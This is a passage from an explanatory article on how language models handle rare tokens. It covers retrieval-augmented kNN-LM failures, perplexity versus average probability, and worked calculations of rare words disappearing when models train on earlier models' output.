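The search often fails to find the rare token. When it retrieved 1,024 neighbours, the correct token was missing more than half the time if it had fewer than 10 entries in the datastore. Nishida and colleagues found that the stored vectors of rare tokens are more scattered and usually have a different token as their nearest neighbour. The compression that keeps the datastore small also distorts the vectors of rare tokens more. Even a successful search helps little, because a token with six entries can supply at most six of the 1,024 neighbours.

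However, the averages do not prove that perplexity on rare tokens gets worse, because perplexity depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 gives a rare token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.0001 at two positions, and the neighbours give it 0 and 0.2. The neighbours have the lower average, 0.1 against 0.3, but the mixture gives 0.45 and 0.05, which lowers the perplexity on that token from 129 to about 7. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the mixture can cut a probability by at most a quarter, but it can make a very small one many times larger. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their averages differ from perplexity. They also found that the neighbours improved a smaller share of predictions as tokens became rarer, so the datastore makes most predictions of rare tokens slightly worse, even if it lowers the perplexity.

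The experiment did not test the approach many current systems use, which puts retrieved passages into the prompt, where the model can copy a rare name directly.

### Training on model-written text

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which tends to contain a narrower range of rare words, as the comparison of nine text collections at the start showed. White and Arase warn that training on such text may make models lose more rare words. They cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", in which models get worse as they are repeatedly trained on earlier models' output.

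A simple calculation shows how decoding could cause this. In the earlier example, people use one frequent token 60% of the time and each of ten rare tokens 4% of the time. A model learns these probabilities perfectly and writes text using nucleus sampling with a share of 0.9. The next model learns perfectly from that text alone, writes in the same way, and so on.

| Text written by | Rare tokens still in use | Their total share |
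|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 40% |
| First model | 8 | 35% |
| Second model | 6 | 29% |
| Third model | 4 | 21% |
| Fourth model | 3 | 17% |
| Fifth model | 2 | 12% |
| Sixth model | 1 | 6% |
| Seventh model | 0 | 0% |

Every model in the chain fits its training text exactly, so better training would not help. The cut-off removes the least likely tokens each time, and the next model cannot recover them.

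Ordinary sampling has no cut-off, but it can still lose rare tokens by chance. If each model in the Zipf example generated only a million tokens, the token at rank 50,000 would have a 17% chance of being absent from the first model's text. By the tenth model, the chance would be 74%, compared with 22% for the token at rank 10,000 and practically zero for rank 100. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, this kind of loss would affect only names and phrases much rarer than the token at rank 50,000.

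Both calculations assume that each model learns only from the one before it. If people wrote half of every model's training text, each of the ten rare tokens would always keep at least half of its original probability.
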